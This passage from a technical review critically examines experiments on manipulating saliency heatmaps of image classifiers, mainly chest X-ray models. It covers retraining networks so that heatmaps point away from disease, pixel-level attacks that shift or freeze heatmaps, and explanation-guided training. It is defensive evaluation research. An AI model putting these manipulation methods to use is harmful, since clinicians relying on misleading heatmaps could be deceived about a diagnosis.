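| DenseNet, vanilla gradient | 0.058 (0.723, 0.730) | 0.026 (0.802, 0.762) |
| DenseNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.012 (0.759, 0.605) | 0.010 (0.749, 0.732) |
| DenseNet, SmoothGrad | 0.037 (0.646, 0.616) | 0.046 (0.793, 0.680) |
| DenseNet, LRP | 0.005 (0.707, 0.762) | −0.003 (0.764, 0.735) |
| ViT, vanilla gradient | 0.040 (0.722, 0.681) | 0.059 (0.686, 0.690) |
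| ViT, Integrated Gradients | 0.045 (0.742, 0.679) | 0.086 (0.679, 0.713) |
| ViT, SmoothGrad | 0.064 (0.744, 0.663) | 0.082 (0.677, 0.675) |
| ViT, LRP | 0.010 (0.600, 0.503) | 0.002 (0.611, 0.490) |
| Swin-ViT, vanilla gradient | 0.028 (0.713, 0.744) | 0.050 (0.705, 0.756) |
| Swin-ViT, Integrated Gradients | 0.183 (0.741, 0.734) | 0.100 (0.728, 0.701) |
| Swin-ViT, SmoothGrad | 0.243 (0.724, 0.723) | 0.101 (0.748, 0.704) |
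| Swin-ViT, LRP | – (0.778, 0.752) | −0.001 (0.719, 0.697) |

The missing value is for a pipeline whose fine-tuning did not converge. Only the four Swin-ViT pipelines with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad reached a rank gap of 0.1. The mass gaps are similar, and the largest (0.174) is again for Swin-ViT with SmoothGrad from random weights.

The gaps are modest compared with the pilot, where the hit rate for atelectasis differed by 0.55 between the two versions. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the measures differ. The pilot also used Grad-CAM, which the main experiment leaves out. Grad-CAM has only a few dozen cells to rearrange, while a gradient heatmap has a separate score for each of about 50,000 pixels. Similarly, Heo and colleagues found LRP easier to manipulate at a late layer than at the pixels. The small gaps for DenseNet are therefore weak evidence of how robust it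 is with Grad-CAM, the method that located findings best in the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues.

### How much accuracy the networks lost

Baniecki and colleagues single out Swin-ViT with SmoothGrad, trained from random weights. Its rank gap of 0.243 is the largest in the study, but its two versions have nearly the same AUROC (0.724 and 0.723). Someone who tested only their classification performance could not tell which version a developer had trained to produce heatmaps that point away from the disease.

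However, both values are about 0.035 below the network's AUROC before fine-tuning. The same network lost only 0.017 and 0.024 with Integrated Gradients and still had a rank gap of 0.183. This is probably the clearest case in the main experiment of heatmaps that moved with little loss of AUROC.

Other pipelines lost far more AUROC. DenseNet with Integrated Gradients, starting from random weights, stayed at 0.759 when trained toward the masks but fell to 0.605 when trained away from them, and its rank gap was only 0.012. An acceptance test would probably reject the version trained away from the masks. In 18 of the 24 pipelines, the version trained toward the masks had the higher AUROC, and its average lead across all 24 was 0.03. Baniecki and colleagues claim only that some pairs show no change in predictive performance, which is correct, but the pilot results are more favorable to an attacker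 than the results across all 24 pipelines.

These comparisons are rough. Baniecki and colleagues had two validation sets, 4,085 CheXpert images and the 234 CheXlocalize images, and do not specify which they used for the final AUROCs. If they used the smaller set, the AUROC for lung lesions depends on a single positive image, and a change in that image's rank could noticeably shift the average over all findings.

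Equal AUROCs also don't prove that a heatmap is false. The experiment shows that networks with equal AUROCs can have heatmaps that look very different to a radiologist. But as in the ImageNet experiments, fine-tuning could have changed what the networks rely on, not only their explanations, and Baniecki and colleagues report no pixel-removal test to check this.

### Why a small gap may not mean robustness

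LRP looks by far the most robust method as the gap is defined, with rank gaps from −0.003 to 0.010. Baniecki and colleagues attribute these small gaps to poor optimisation and suggest that future work could use a version of LRP adapted to transformers.

The AUROCs support their explanation. When they trained ViT with LRP away from the masks, its AUROC fell to chance level, at 0.503 starting from random weights and 0.490 starting from RadImageNet weights. The training badly damaged the network without moving the heatmaps, whereas a robust pipeline would resist the change to its heatmaps and keep its diagnoses.

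Other evidence points to the optimiser. Heo and colleagues moved LRP heatmaps on most images for VGG19 and ResNet50, although they targeted a late layer and used a variant of LRP that applies a different rule in the convolutional layers. The theorem by Anders and colleagues covers the ε-rule that Baniecki and colleagues used. If X-rays have few independent directions of variation, there should therefore be networks with the same predictions but very different LRP heatmaps.

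The ε-rule may itself make training difficult, because the sum of contributions it divides by can be close to zero. If a neuron receives 2 and −1.999, the sum is 0.001, and the rule passes back roughly 2,000 and −2,000 times the neuron's relevance. The $\epsilon$ of 0.000001 in this study is too small to prevent that. If values like these reached the pixels, the rescaling would make a few pixels extremely bright and the rest nearly black. A small change in the weights could then change the heatmap completely, which would make it hard to optimise.

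The same problem affects every gap in the study. The formal definition of $\mathcal R$ uses the networks that minimise each alignment loss, but the study computed each gap from the networks that one optimiser reached in 25 epochs. Baniecki and colleagues also used $\alpha = 1$ throughout, whereas Heo and colleagues chose a separate penalty strength for each network, manipulation and target method. A determined supplier could train longer, try many settings and keep the network with the most misleading heatmaps. The large gaps show that heatmaps can move at least this far, but a small gap doesn't rule out larger movement.

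There is also a mismatch between the loss and the measure. Consider an image of 100 pixels with a mask of 10, and two heatmaps that a network might produce when trained away from the mask:

| Heatmap | Misalignment loss | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every pixel fully bright | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| One bright pixel outside the mask, the rest black | 89 | 0 |

The second heatmap has worse mass accuracy, because none of its score lies in the mask. But the loss is much lower for the first, because the inverted mask has 90 bright pixels and the first heatmap matches nearly all of them. The optimiser may therefore stop at a heatmap that is bright everywhere.

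Something like this seems to have happened in extreme cases, where Baniecki and colleagues obtained heatmaps that attributed the prediction to most of the image, including areas outside the lungs. Such a heatmap is uninformative, and a user might distrust it. A heatmap that clearly marks a single wrong spot could do more harm, but this loss does not specifically reward that result.

### Architecture, pre-training and random seeds

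To compare architectures and methods, Baniecki and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the differences for individual images. The regression predicts a rank gap of 0.021 for the baseline, a DenseNet with vanilla gradient and random starting weights, and adds a fixed amount for each change to the pipeline.

| Change to the pipeline | Effect on mass gap | Effect on rank gap |
|---|---|---|
| ViT instead of DenseNet | +0.031 | +0.025 |
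| Swin-ViT instead of DenseNet | +0.058 | +0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients instead of vanilla gradient | +0.026 | +0.029 |
| SmoothGrad instead of vanilla gradient | +0.038 | +0.052 |
| LRP instead of vanilla gradient | −0.044 | −0.030 |
| RadImageNet instead of random weights | −0.003 | −0.019 |

All of these effects have p-values below 10⁻¹⁸ except that of RadImageNet on the mass gap, which has a p-value of 0.15. Because the effect of RadImageNet is negative for both measures, Baniecki and colleagues conclude that pre-training on it makes pipelines more robust, but their evidence supports this only for rank accuracy.

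Even for rank accuracy, the average is misleading. With LRP excluded, pre-training reduced the rank gap in four of nine matched comparisons and increased it in the other five. The average gap fell only because of large drops for Swin-ViT with Integrated Gradients (from 0.183 to 0.100) and SmoothGrad (from 0.243 to 0.101). Across the other seven comparisons, the gap rose by about 0.01 on average. The gap increased in all three ViT comparisons, so these results give no reason to expect pre-training to protect a ViT's heatmaps.

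The tiny p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence. The 234 validation images come from 200 patients and contain 537 annotated findings of the nine types. If each finding entered the regression once for each of the 23 pipelines with a measured gap, the regression had over 12,000 observations. An ordinary regression treats them all as independent, and Baniecki and colleagues describe no correction for repeated images or patients.

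When comparing pipelines, reusing the same networks is probably a more serious problem than reusing the same images. Every pipeline processed the same images, so an X-ray with an unusually movable heatmap can raise the gap for all of them. But Baniecki and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and every image of a given finding passed through the same pair of fine-tuned networks. Testing more X-rays would measure those networks more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether another training run would give the same result. Watson and colleagues' X-ray networks had clearly different heatmaps when only the seed changed.

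Treating pipelines rather than images as the observations gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. The published gaps allow six comparisons between SmoothGrad and vanilla gradient, one for each architecture and starting point. The differences average 0.052, the same as the effect the regression estimates for the rank gap, but their standard error is about 0.034, compared with 0.0025 in the regression. By this rougher calculation, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

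The difference between architectures is better supported. ViT had a larger rank gap than DenseNet in seven of eight matched comparisons, and Swin-ViT had a larger gap than DenseNet in six of seven. Both exceptions used vanilla gradient and random starting weights.

But a larger gap may arise partly because the optimiser can steer transformers more easily. DenseNet uses ReLU, whose slope is constant except for a jump at zero, while standard vision transformers use a smooth alternative. A penalty on gradients depends on how the slopes change, so a smooth network gives the optimiser more information. Baniecki and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a better attack on DenseNet could narrow the gap.

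Several runs with different seeds would help separate these possibilities. Fine-tuning pairs of networks on the classification loss alone would also help, because the differences between their heatmaps would show how large a gap arises by chance.

### SmoothGrad

Heo and colleagues found SmoothGrad much harder to fool than methods that use the gradient at a single point. Baniecki and colleagues, who ran different attacks, found it less robust on average than vanilla gradient.

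Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19 to move only its vanilla gradient heatmaps onto the frame, then checked whether its SmoothGrad heatmaps moved there too. They eventually did, but by then the network had lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy. An attack that has to transfer from one method to another is weaker than one that targets the second method directly.

They also don't report how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained to fool vanilla gradient itself in this way. In their other experiments, they chose not to train against vanilla gradient at a late layer, because its heatmaps were too noisy. The loss of 10 points may therefore partly reflect how hard vanilla gradient is to train against.

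Baniecki and colleagues attacked SmoothGrad directly by including it in the loss, averaging over 20 noisy copies of each image. On Swin-ViT, this produced the largest gap in the study. The direct attack is the better evidence on whether SmoothGrad protects a hospital against weight manipulation. A supplier who knows that the hospital uses SmoothGrad can target it, so it isn't a dependable defence.

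It doesn't follow that SmoothGrad is generally weaker than vanilla gradient. The rank gaps for the two methods differ by these amounts:

| Network | SmoothGrad minus vanilla gradient, from random weights | From RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | −0.021 | +0.020 |
| ViT | +0.024 | +0.023 |
| Swin-ViT | +0.215 | +0.051 |

One pipeline accounts for more than two thirds of the total difference, and without it the average falls from 0.052 to 0.019. DenseNet is the only convolutional network in the comparison and so the closest to VGG19. On DenseNet, SmoothGrad had the smaller gap from one starting point and the larger gap from the other. Training DenseNet from random weights to change its SmoothGrad maps also lowered AUROC by 0.115 to 0.145. This is consistent with the view of Heo and colleagues that fooling SmoothGrad on a convolutional network greatly reduces performance, but the version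 that started from RadImageNet weights gained 0.021 when trained toward the masks and lost 0.092 when trained away from them.

SmoothGrad may make the optimiser's task easier on some networks, because the masks are solid areas and an averaged heatmap can fill a solid area more evenly than a noisy raw gradient. A larger gap would then be partly due to less noisy heatmaps.

The noise was also fairly weak. Its standard deviation was 0.1, which is 5 per cent of the pixel range of 2 if Baniecki and colleagues added it to the scaled images. Smilkov and colleagues got their clearest heatmaps with 10 to 20 per cent. Stronger smoothing might make the attack harder, but neither study tested this with SmoothGrad in the loss.

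### Differences between findings

For ViT only, Baniecki and colleagues also plotted the differences for individual images, grouped by finding. The differences between the two versions were largest for images with an enlarged cardiomediastinum. The researchers treat this as a difference in robustness between findings, but other properties of the data could also produce it.

The gap in mass accuracy between the two versions depends partly on the size of the mask. Suppose that, starting from a uniform heatmap, training toward the mask doubles every score inside it and training away halves every such score. If the mask covers 5 per cent of the image, mass accuracy is 0.095 after training toward the mask and 0.026 after training away, a gap of 0.07. If the mask covers 25 per cent, the values are 0.40 and 0.14, a gap of 0.26. The gap is almost four times as large for the larger mask, even though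 fine-tuning changed the scores by the same factors.

Mask sizes in CheXlocalize vary enough for this to matter. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents a chest X-ray classifier that scores image patches, reports that the median mask in the test set covers 9.92 per cent of the image. For atelectasis, the classifier's hit rate was 0.75 on masks above that finding's median size and 0.36 on the rest. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the rates were 0.42 and 0.17.

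The correlations in the study by Baniecki and colleagues also suggest that overlap depends partly on the image. When the heatmap from one version of the network overlaps well with an image's mask, the heatmap from the other version tends to as well, with correlations of 0.61 for mass accuracy and 0.63 for rank accuracy. Large masks would have this effect, because they cover more of any heatmap, however the network was trained.

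Mask size may not be the whole explanation. The number of examples differs enormously between findings:

| Finding | Positive images for fine-tuning | Positive images for measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 310 | 126 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 298 | 109 |
| Atelectasis | 178 | 80 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 175 | 68 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 120 | 67 |
| Oedema | 85 | 45 |
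| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 35 | 33 |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax | 10 | 8 |

With only 10 or 14 examples for fine-tuning, a model may not have learned where to put the heatmap, so a small gap for pneumothorax or lung lesions would be weak evidence of robustness. The gap for lung lesions also depends on a single X-ray. Lung opacity and enlarged cardiomediastinum together make up 44 per cent of the combined result if Baniecki and colleagues weighted all images equally, while the one lung-lesion X-ray makes up a ninth if they weighted all findings equally.

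Lung opacity had even more examples than enlarged cardiomediastinum but did not show the largest differences, so the number of examples can't explain everything either. Position might also matter, because the cardiomediastinum is always in the middle of the chest, while opacities can appear almost anywhere in the lungs. To match the masks for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a network only needs to learn to highlight the centre of every image, much like the fixed frame that Heo and colleagues used, whereas it has to find each opacity to match the masks for those.

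Cardiomegaly would be a useful test of whether position explains the gap. Like an enlarged cardiomediastinum, an enlarged heart is large and nearly always in the same place, but cardiomegaly had only 175 images for fine-tuning. If the gaps for the two conditions matched after accounting for mask size, position would be the most likely explanation. A large gap would then mainly show that the network had learned where the organ usually is, which it could do without recognising any disease.

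## Experiments that alter the image and leave the network alone

An outsider who can't retrain a network has to manipulate its heatmaps by changing the input image. In experiments on photographs and medical images, small changes to the pixels moved heatmaps a long way without changing the prediction. It is less clear how much of this reflects a flaw in the attribution methods, since a changed heatmap may correctly describe how the network processes the changed image.

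### The shared objective

These attacks search for an altered image that meets three conditions. The change must be too small for a person to notice, the prediction must stay the same, and the heatmap must move, either away from the original or toward a target that the attacker has chosen. Dombrowski and colleagues express the version with a target as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal L = \|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

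Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered image, $h$ is the heatmap, $h^t$ is the target heatmap and $g$ is the full list of the network's outputs. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalizes changes in the outputs. In an attack without a target, the first term instead rewards distance from the original heatmap.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images without aiming for a particular heatmap. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found changes too small to see that kept the predicted label the same but produced very different heatmaps, including with Integrated Gradients.

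Dombrowski and colleagues then showed that an attacker can choose the new heatmap. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one until its heatmap matched the other's, which could give a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. They tested 100 images with each of six attribution methods on a VGG-16 network. No classification changed, and the outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. LRP was among the six methods, but it used a different rule from the ε-rule, whose heatmaps Baniecki and colleagues could hardly change by retraining. The curvature in Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem helps explain why such small changes to an image can be enough to change its heatmap.

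### Similarity maps in a vision-language model

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes an attack on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify an image, it compares the list for the whole image with the lists for several possible labels. It also produces a list for each patch of the image, and colouring each patch by its similarity to a word gives a heatmap for that word.

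The X-Shift attack makes selected image patches more similar to a word the attacker chooses, without changing the whole-image prediction. In one example, CLIP still recognises a bench, but the heatmap shifts from the bench to the background.

Babadi and Karimipour used IoU to compare the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack for three versions of CLIP. Both sets contain the same number of patches, so the IoU can be converted into the rough share of top patches that stayed the same.

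| Images | IoU of top patches | Share of top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

The attack replaced about a third of the top patches on ImageNet and much less on Flickr30k. A second measure, which compares whole maps, not just the top patches, stayed at 0.98 or higher in a test across the three models. Babadi and Karimipour attribute this to the smoothness of CLIP's maps. They also define the overlap on the map for a "target concept", which elsewhere in the study means the attacker's word. If it means the same here, the overlap figures do not directly measure how far the map for the predicted label moved.

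X-Shift changed none of the label probabilities by more than 0.004. This is weak evidence that the prediction was stable, because standard attacks that did change the label moved the probabilities by at most 0.006. Whether the label changed is more informative. In a comparison on two examples, X-Shift kept the label and the standard attacks did not. The standard attacks moved the top patches further, but they were allowed to change each pixel by up to half the brightness range, compared with 4 of 255 levels for X-Shift.

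Babadi and Karimipour did not compare X-Shift with random noise of the same size, and one of their tests raises doubts about what moves the maps. Without the term designed to redirect the heatmap, the attack gave an IoU of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. So the reduced attack changed the top patches more, although they describe its effect as minimal.

The study calls the attack "grey-box" and says it needs no access to the model's parameters, but the attack uses gradients, which in practice requires a copy of the model. This is a small obstacle for CLIP, which anyone can download, but an attacker targeting a private model would have to prepare the image on a different one. Images prepared on one version of CLIP had less effect on the others, with IoUs of 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the version they were made for.

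All these figures compare a clean map with an attacked one, not with an outline of the object, so they don't measure how much alignment fell. CLIP's prediction also comes from the whole-image list and its map from the patch lists, so an attack that changes one but not the other is weak evidence about gradient methods, which compute the heatmap from the predicted score itself.

### An attack that needs no gradients

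*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the predictions and heatmaps that a system returns. The attack takes a picture of the class that the network ranks second and faintly blends the most important pixels, according to that picture's heatmap, into the original image. The paper tests the attack on ImageNet photographs with the small convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

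The experiment compared the attack with ordinary random noise by measuring the total absolute change each caused in the heatmap, as a percentage of the original total. The next table gives the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, at the faintest blend, where the added picture has a weight of 3 per cent.

| Share of the picture's positive features added | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
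|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 | 15.1 | 25.9 | 11.0 |
| 5% | 27.2 | 29.1 | 54.2 | 23.2 |
| 20% | 49.0 | 41.9 | 88.6 | 41.1 |

On the transformer, the attack changed the heatmaps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, noise changed them slightly more than the attack at the two smaller doses, although Pesce and colleagues claim their attack significantly outperforms noise. With vanilla gradient, however, the attack beat noise on ResNet-18, by 41.1 to 34.5 per cent at the 5 per cent dose.

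The percentages are hard to translate into what a user would see. If every score in a heatmap doubled, the measured change would be 100 per cent, but the picture would look the same after rescaling. The attack also has no target, so it can disturb a heatmap but not move it to a chosen region. At this blend, confidence falls by less than 1.5 percentage points on average in all the cases above, but the average could be this small even if the label flipped for a few images.

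Someone without access to a model's internals can therefore disturb its heatmaps, at least on this transformer. On the convolutional network, plain noise disturbs the heatmaps almost as much as deliberate changes to the image do, which may matter more in practice.

### Chest X-rays attacked in both directions

The most thorough test on medical images is in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* by Zhang, Chao and colleagues (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They trained a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 to recognise five findings on CheXpert images, then altered 202 test images in two ways. One attack moved the heatmap toward a square in the top right corner without changing the prediction. The other reversed the prediction without changing the heatmap, an attack Noppel would call explanation-preserving.

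They measured heatmap similarity with SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The ranges below cover both networks and seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

| Attack | AUROC before | AUROC after | Similarity to original heatmap | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the heatmap, hold the prediction | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32–0.54 | 0.65–0.94 |
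| Reverse the prediction, hold the heatmap | 0.88 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.76–0.88 | – |

The first row is the medical counterpart of Dombrowski and colleagues' result. A heatmap over the corner of an X-ray can't show the disease, yet the classifier performed as well as before. The published example shows the highlighted areas moving toward the corner. This matters because the target is blank outside the square, so a heatmap that only went dark might also resemble it. Grad-CAM matched the target least well (0.65 on both networks), perhaps because its coarse grid makes a sharp square hard to reproduce.

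The AUROC near zero in the second attack means that the networks ranked almost every healthy case above the diseased ones. For one patient, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1 to 2 per cent while the heatmaps stayed similar, so a doctor who used the heatmap to check the prediction would have had no warning.

A familiar-looking heatmap is therefore no evidence that the diagnosis is right, though the heatmaps may still be faithful. A network can use the same part of the lung to produce opposite diagnoses, and rescaling a map to a fixed brightness removes information about how strong the evidence was.

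Zhang and colleagues also propose scoring attribution methods by the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the heatmap. The correlation was at most 0.13 in the first attack and 0.26 in the second. Low values are expected because the attacks searched for images on which only one of the two changed. The scores therefore describe the worst case rather than performance on the images a hospital would normally see.

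The researchers ran a more realistic test on a commercial prototype whose weights they couldn't access. They altered images to reverse the predictions of three of their own models, then gave those images to the prototype. Its average AUROC on four findings fell by 8.6 per cent, a much weaker effect than on their own models, and its heatmaps stayed very similar (above 0.88). They report no attempt to move the prototype's heatmaps while keeping its predictions fixed, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could do so.

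Two radiologists practised on 150 labelled pairs of original and altered X-rays, then tried to pick the altered image in each of 270 pairs. The one with 15 years of experience was right 44.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with guessing. The other, with two years of experience, was right 23.3 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the changes are hard to spot and suggest that experience helps.

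The second result, 63 correct answers out of 270, is far too low to be bad luck, since guessing would give about 135. Unless this reader could decline to answer, they probably saw some difference between the images and usually mistook the original for the altered one. The changes may therefore have been visible, though hard to identify as tampering.

### Skin, retina and chest images with smaller changes

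Medical images also change without any attacker, through compression or different scanner settings. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested deliberate and ordinary changes on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, a preprint led by researchers at the University of Genoa. They used eight networks and ten attribution methods.

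Their attack lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original heatmap, much like the top-k fooling of Heo and colleagues, but by altering the image. No pixel could change by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels. They attacked 100 random images for each method and discarded any altered image whose prediction changed. On the chest X-rays, the attacked heatmaps of the convolutional networks had these similarities (SSIM) to the originals:

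| Network | Vanilla gradient | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Grad-CAM++ is a later variant of Grad-CAM. On the four transformers, AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to transformers, scored from 0.53 to 0.92, while LibraGrad, a gradient method, scored from 0.27 to 0.39.

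The ranking depends partly on the measure. Repetto and colleagues argue that SSIM treats a heatmap as changed even when its bright spots only move to neighbouring pixels. They therefore also averaged each heatmap over 3 by 3 blocks, treated the result as a probability distribution and measured how far the distributions for the clean and attacked images diverged. By this measure, vanilla gradient on the X-ray ResNet50 scored 0.76, about the same as SmoothGrad's 0.75. The attack had changed the heatmap's fine detail but not the general area it highlighted. The second measure is probably more relevant to a radiologist who looks at regions.

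SmoothGrad's SSIM scores may understate its stability. On the skin images with ResNet50, it scored 0.62 under attack, 0.62 after a reduction in contrast, 0.61 after JPEG compression and 0.61 after speckle noise. Four such different disturbances are unlikely to do equal damage. A simpler explanation is that SmoothGrad adds fresh random noise on every run, so two heatmaps of the same unaltered image would already differ by about this much. Running it twice on each unaltered image would show whether they do.

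Dombrowski and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad and their own β-smoothing were substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed methods, even when they attacked the smoothed heatmaps directly. But Zhang and colleagues moved SmoothGrad heatmaps toward the corner square with a similarity of 0.82 to 0.88. Repetto and colleagues ran at most 100 search steps per image, compared with a few thousand in Dombrowski's experiments, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better than Repetto's table indicates. Smoothing seems to make an attack on a single image harder without ruling it out.

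The ordinary disturbances produce a different pattern. The next table gives the results on skin images for ResNet50, which had an accuracy of 0.91 on the unaltered images.

| Disturbance | Accuracy | Similarity of Grad-CAM heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The Grad-CAM heatmaps stayed similar where accuracy held up and changed where it fell. Repetto and colleagues say that explanations changed considerably under lower contrast even though predictions were stable. That is true of ConvNeXt, whose Grad-CAM heatmaps had a similarity of only 0.60, but not of Grad-CAM on the three older convolutional networks (0.86 to 0.92). Compression and speckle noise changed the predictions for many images, and for those images an unchanged heatmap could have been misleading.

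### Blaming the method for the network's weakness

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption, made in most tests, that two images which look alike to a person should have similar heatmaps. The heatmap is supposed to explain the network, which may treat the two images very differently. In one of their examples, random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 changed the predicted label for about half of the noisy copies of an image, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85 per cent. If the output changes that easily, a changed heatmap may correctly reflect an unstable network, yet the usual measures count the change as a fault of the attribution method.

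The objection is stronger when an attack preserves only the label, as in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, because the scores behind the label can still change a great deal. Dombrowski and colleagues held all the outputs almost constant, so it applies less to their work. How well it applies to X-Shift depends on the model. On ImageNet, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the whole image before and after the attack fell to about 0.81 for two of the three versions, so their internal description of the picture had changed noticeably even though the label had not. For the third version, the similarity stayed at 0.95, yet the IoU of the top patches still fell to 0.55.

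Even when the outputs stay constant, the network may still be partly responsible for the change in the heatmap. If the network is sharply curved, the vanilla gradient heatmap of the altered image can be very different and still correct. Someone who reads it as a map of the disease is still misled, so the objection affects what to repair more than the risk to the user.

Kiourti and colleagues propose to compare heatmaps only between images that the network itself treats as similar. For an image $x$ with predicted class $y$ and raw score $F_y(x)$, an image $\tilde x$ counts as similar if

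$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

The robustness score is the average distance $\|h(x) - h(\tilde x)\|_2$ between the heatmap of an image $x$ and the heatmaps of generated images $\tilde x$, so a lower score means more robust heatmaps. A generative adversarial network, trained separately for each $x$, produces the generated images. It is a pair of networks in which one learns to make images that the other can't tell from real ones.

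Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained classifier on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the two were 94.5 and 76.5 per cent accurate. An existing sensitivity measure ranked guided backpropagation third among the explanation methods for the good X-ray classifier and last for the bad one. The new score ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers, which the researchers take as evidence that it measures the method rather than the network.

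The objection is sound, but their measure doesn't yet resolve it. They used $\delta = 5$, a large difference in a raw score. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.40. The loss they print for the image generator makes this worse, because its penalty is largest when the score has not dropped and disappears once the drop reaches $\delta$. Training therefore pushes the network's outputs for the supposedly similar images away from its output for the original. The definition also constrains only one raw score, and Srinivas and Fleuret showed that raw scores can change without changing the probabilities.

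A stable ranking is not strong evidence either. Their robustness score depends on the size of the numbers in a heatmap, so a method that always produces small numbers would score as robust on any network. Unless they rescaled the heatmaps first, this could explain why the ranking never changed.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training typically makes heatmaps more stable when the image changes, but can make them less stable relative to how much the output changes.

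Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, the correlation between the scores of a group of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and had higher fidelity. They ask whether robustness and fidelity conflict, which would fit Smilkov and colleagues' concern that smoothing may remove real information.

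## Training on annotated regions to correct a model

Developers can also use annotated regions to try to correct a network, a method called explanation-guided training. If a classifier relies on the scanner label in the corner of an X-ray, an expert can mark the label as irrelevant, and the developer can retrain the network with a penalty on any attribution that falls there. The developer assumes that a network whose heatmaps avoid the label will also stop using it. But Baniecki and colleagues used a very similar loss just to measure how far heatmaps can move. If, after such training, the heatmaps overlap more with the region an expert marked as relevant, the network may have improved, or only its heatmaps may have changed.

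### Penalising the wrong evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network with the loss

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The middle term penalizes the network for being sensitive to pixels that the annotator marked as irrelevant, with $A_{nd}$ set to 1 for each such pixel $d$. The value of $\lambda_1$, usually 1,000, was chosen to make the first two terms similar in size. The last term discourages large weights $\theta_i$.

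The penalty applies only to irrelevant pixels. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant pixels, because these gradients should often be small when the network is confident, and their right size is not known in advance.

They also found that logarithms of the probabilities worked best. With two classes and a probability $p$ of 0.99, the slope of the probability is only 0.01 times that of the score difference. For the summed logarithms the factor is $1-2p$, or −0.98, so the penalty still affects confident predictions. The model also can't reduce the penalty by adding the same function to all the raw scores, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

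Ross and colleagues tested this approach on tiny artificial pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. When training penalised reliance on the corners, the network used the top row instead. Fifty annotated pictures, 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

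A second dataset, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An uncorrected network was 99.6 per cent accurate in training but only 55 per cent accurate on the test images, compared with 96 per cent on digits without squares.

The penalty could also fail in this example. Suppose the network's output is flat around each of the ten shades, one for each digit, and jumps somewhere between them. The gradient on the square is then zero for every training image, so the penalty is zero and a gradient heatmap would not highlight the square, even though the network can still use its shade to identify the digit.

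### Tests that can tell the difference

Three kinds of test can help to separate a corrected network from a corrected heatmap.

| Test | If the network has improved | If only the heatmap has improved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or reverse the irrelevant cue | Accuracy holds up better than before | Accuracy falls as much as before | The tester must know the cue, and edited images may look unnatural |
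| Use an attribution method that played no part in training | Its heatmaps also move off the cue | Its heatmaps may still show the cue | One retraining can mislead several methods |
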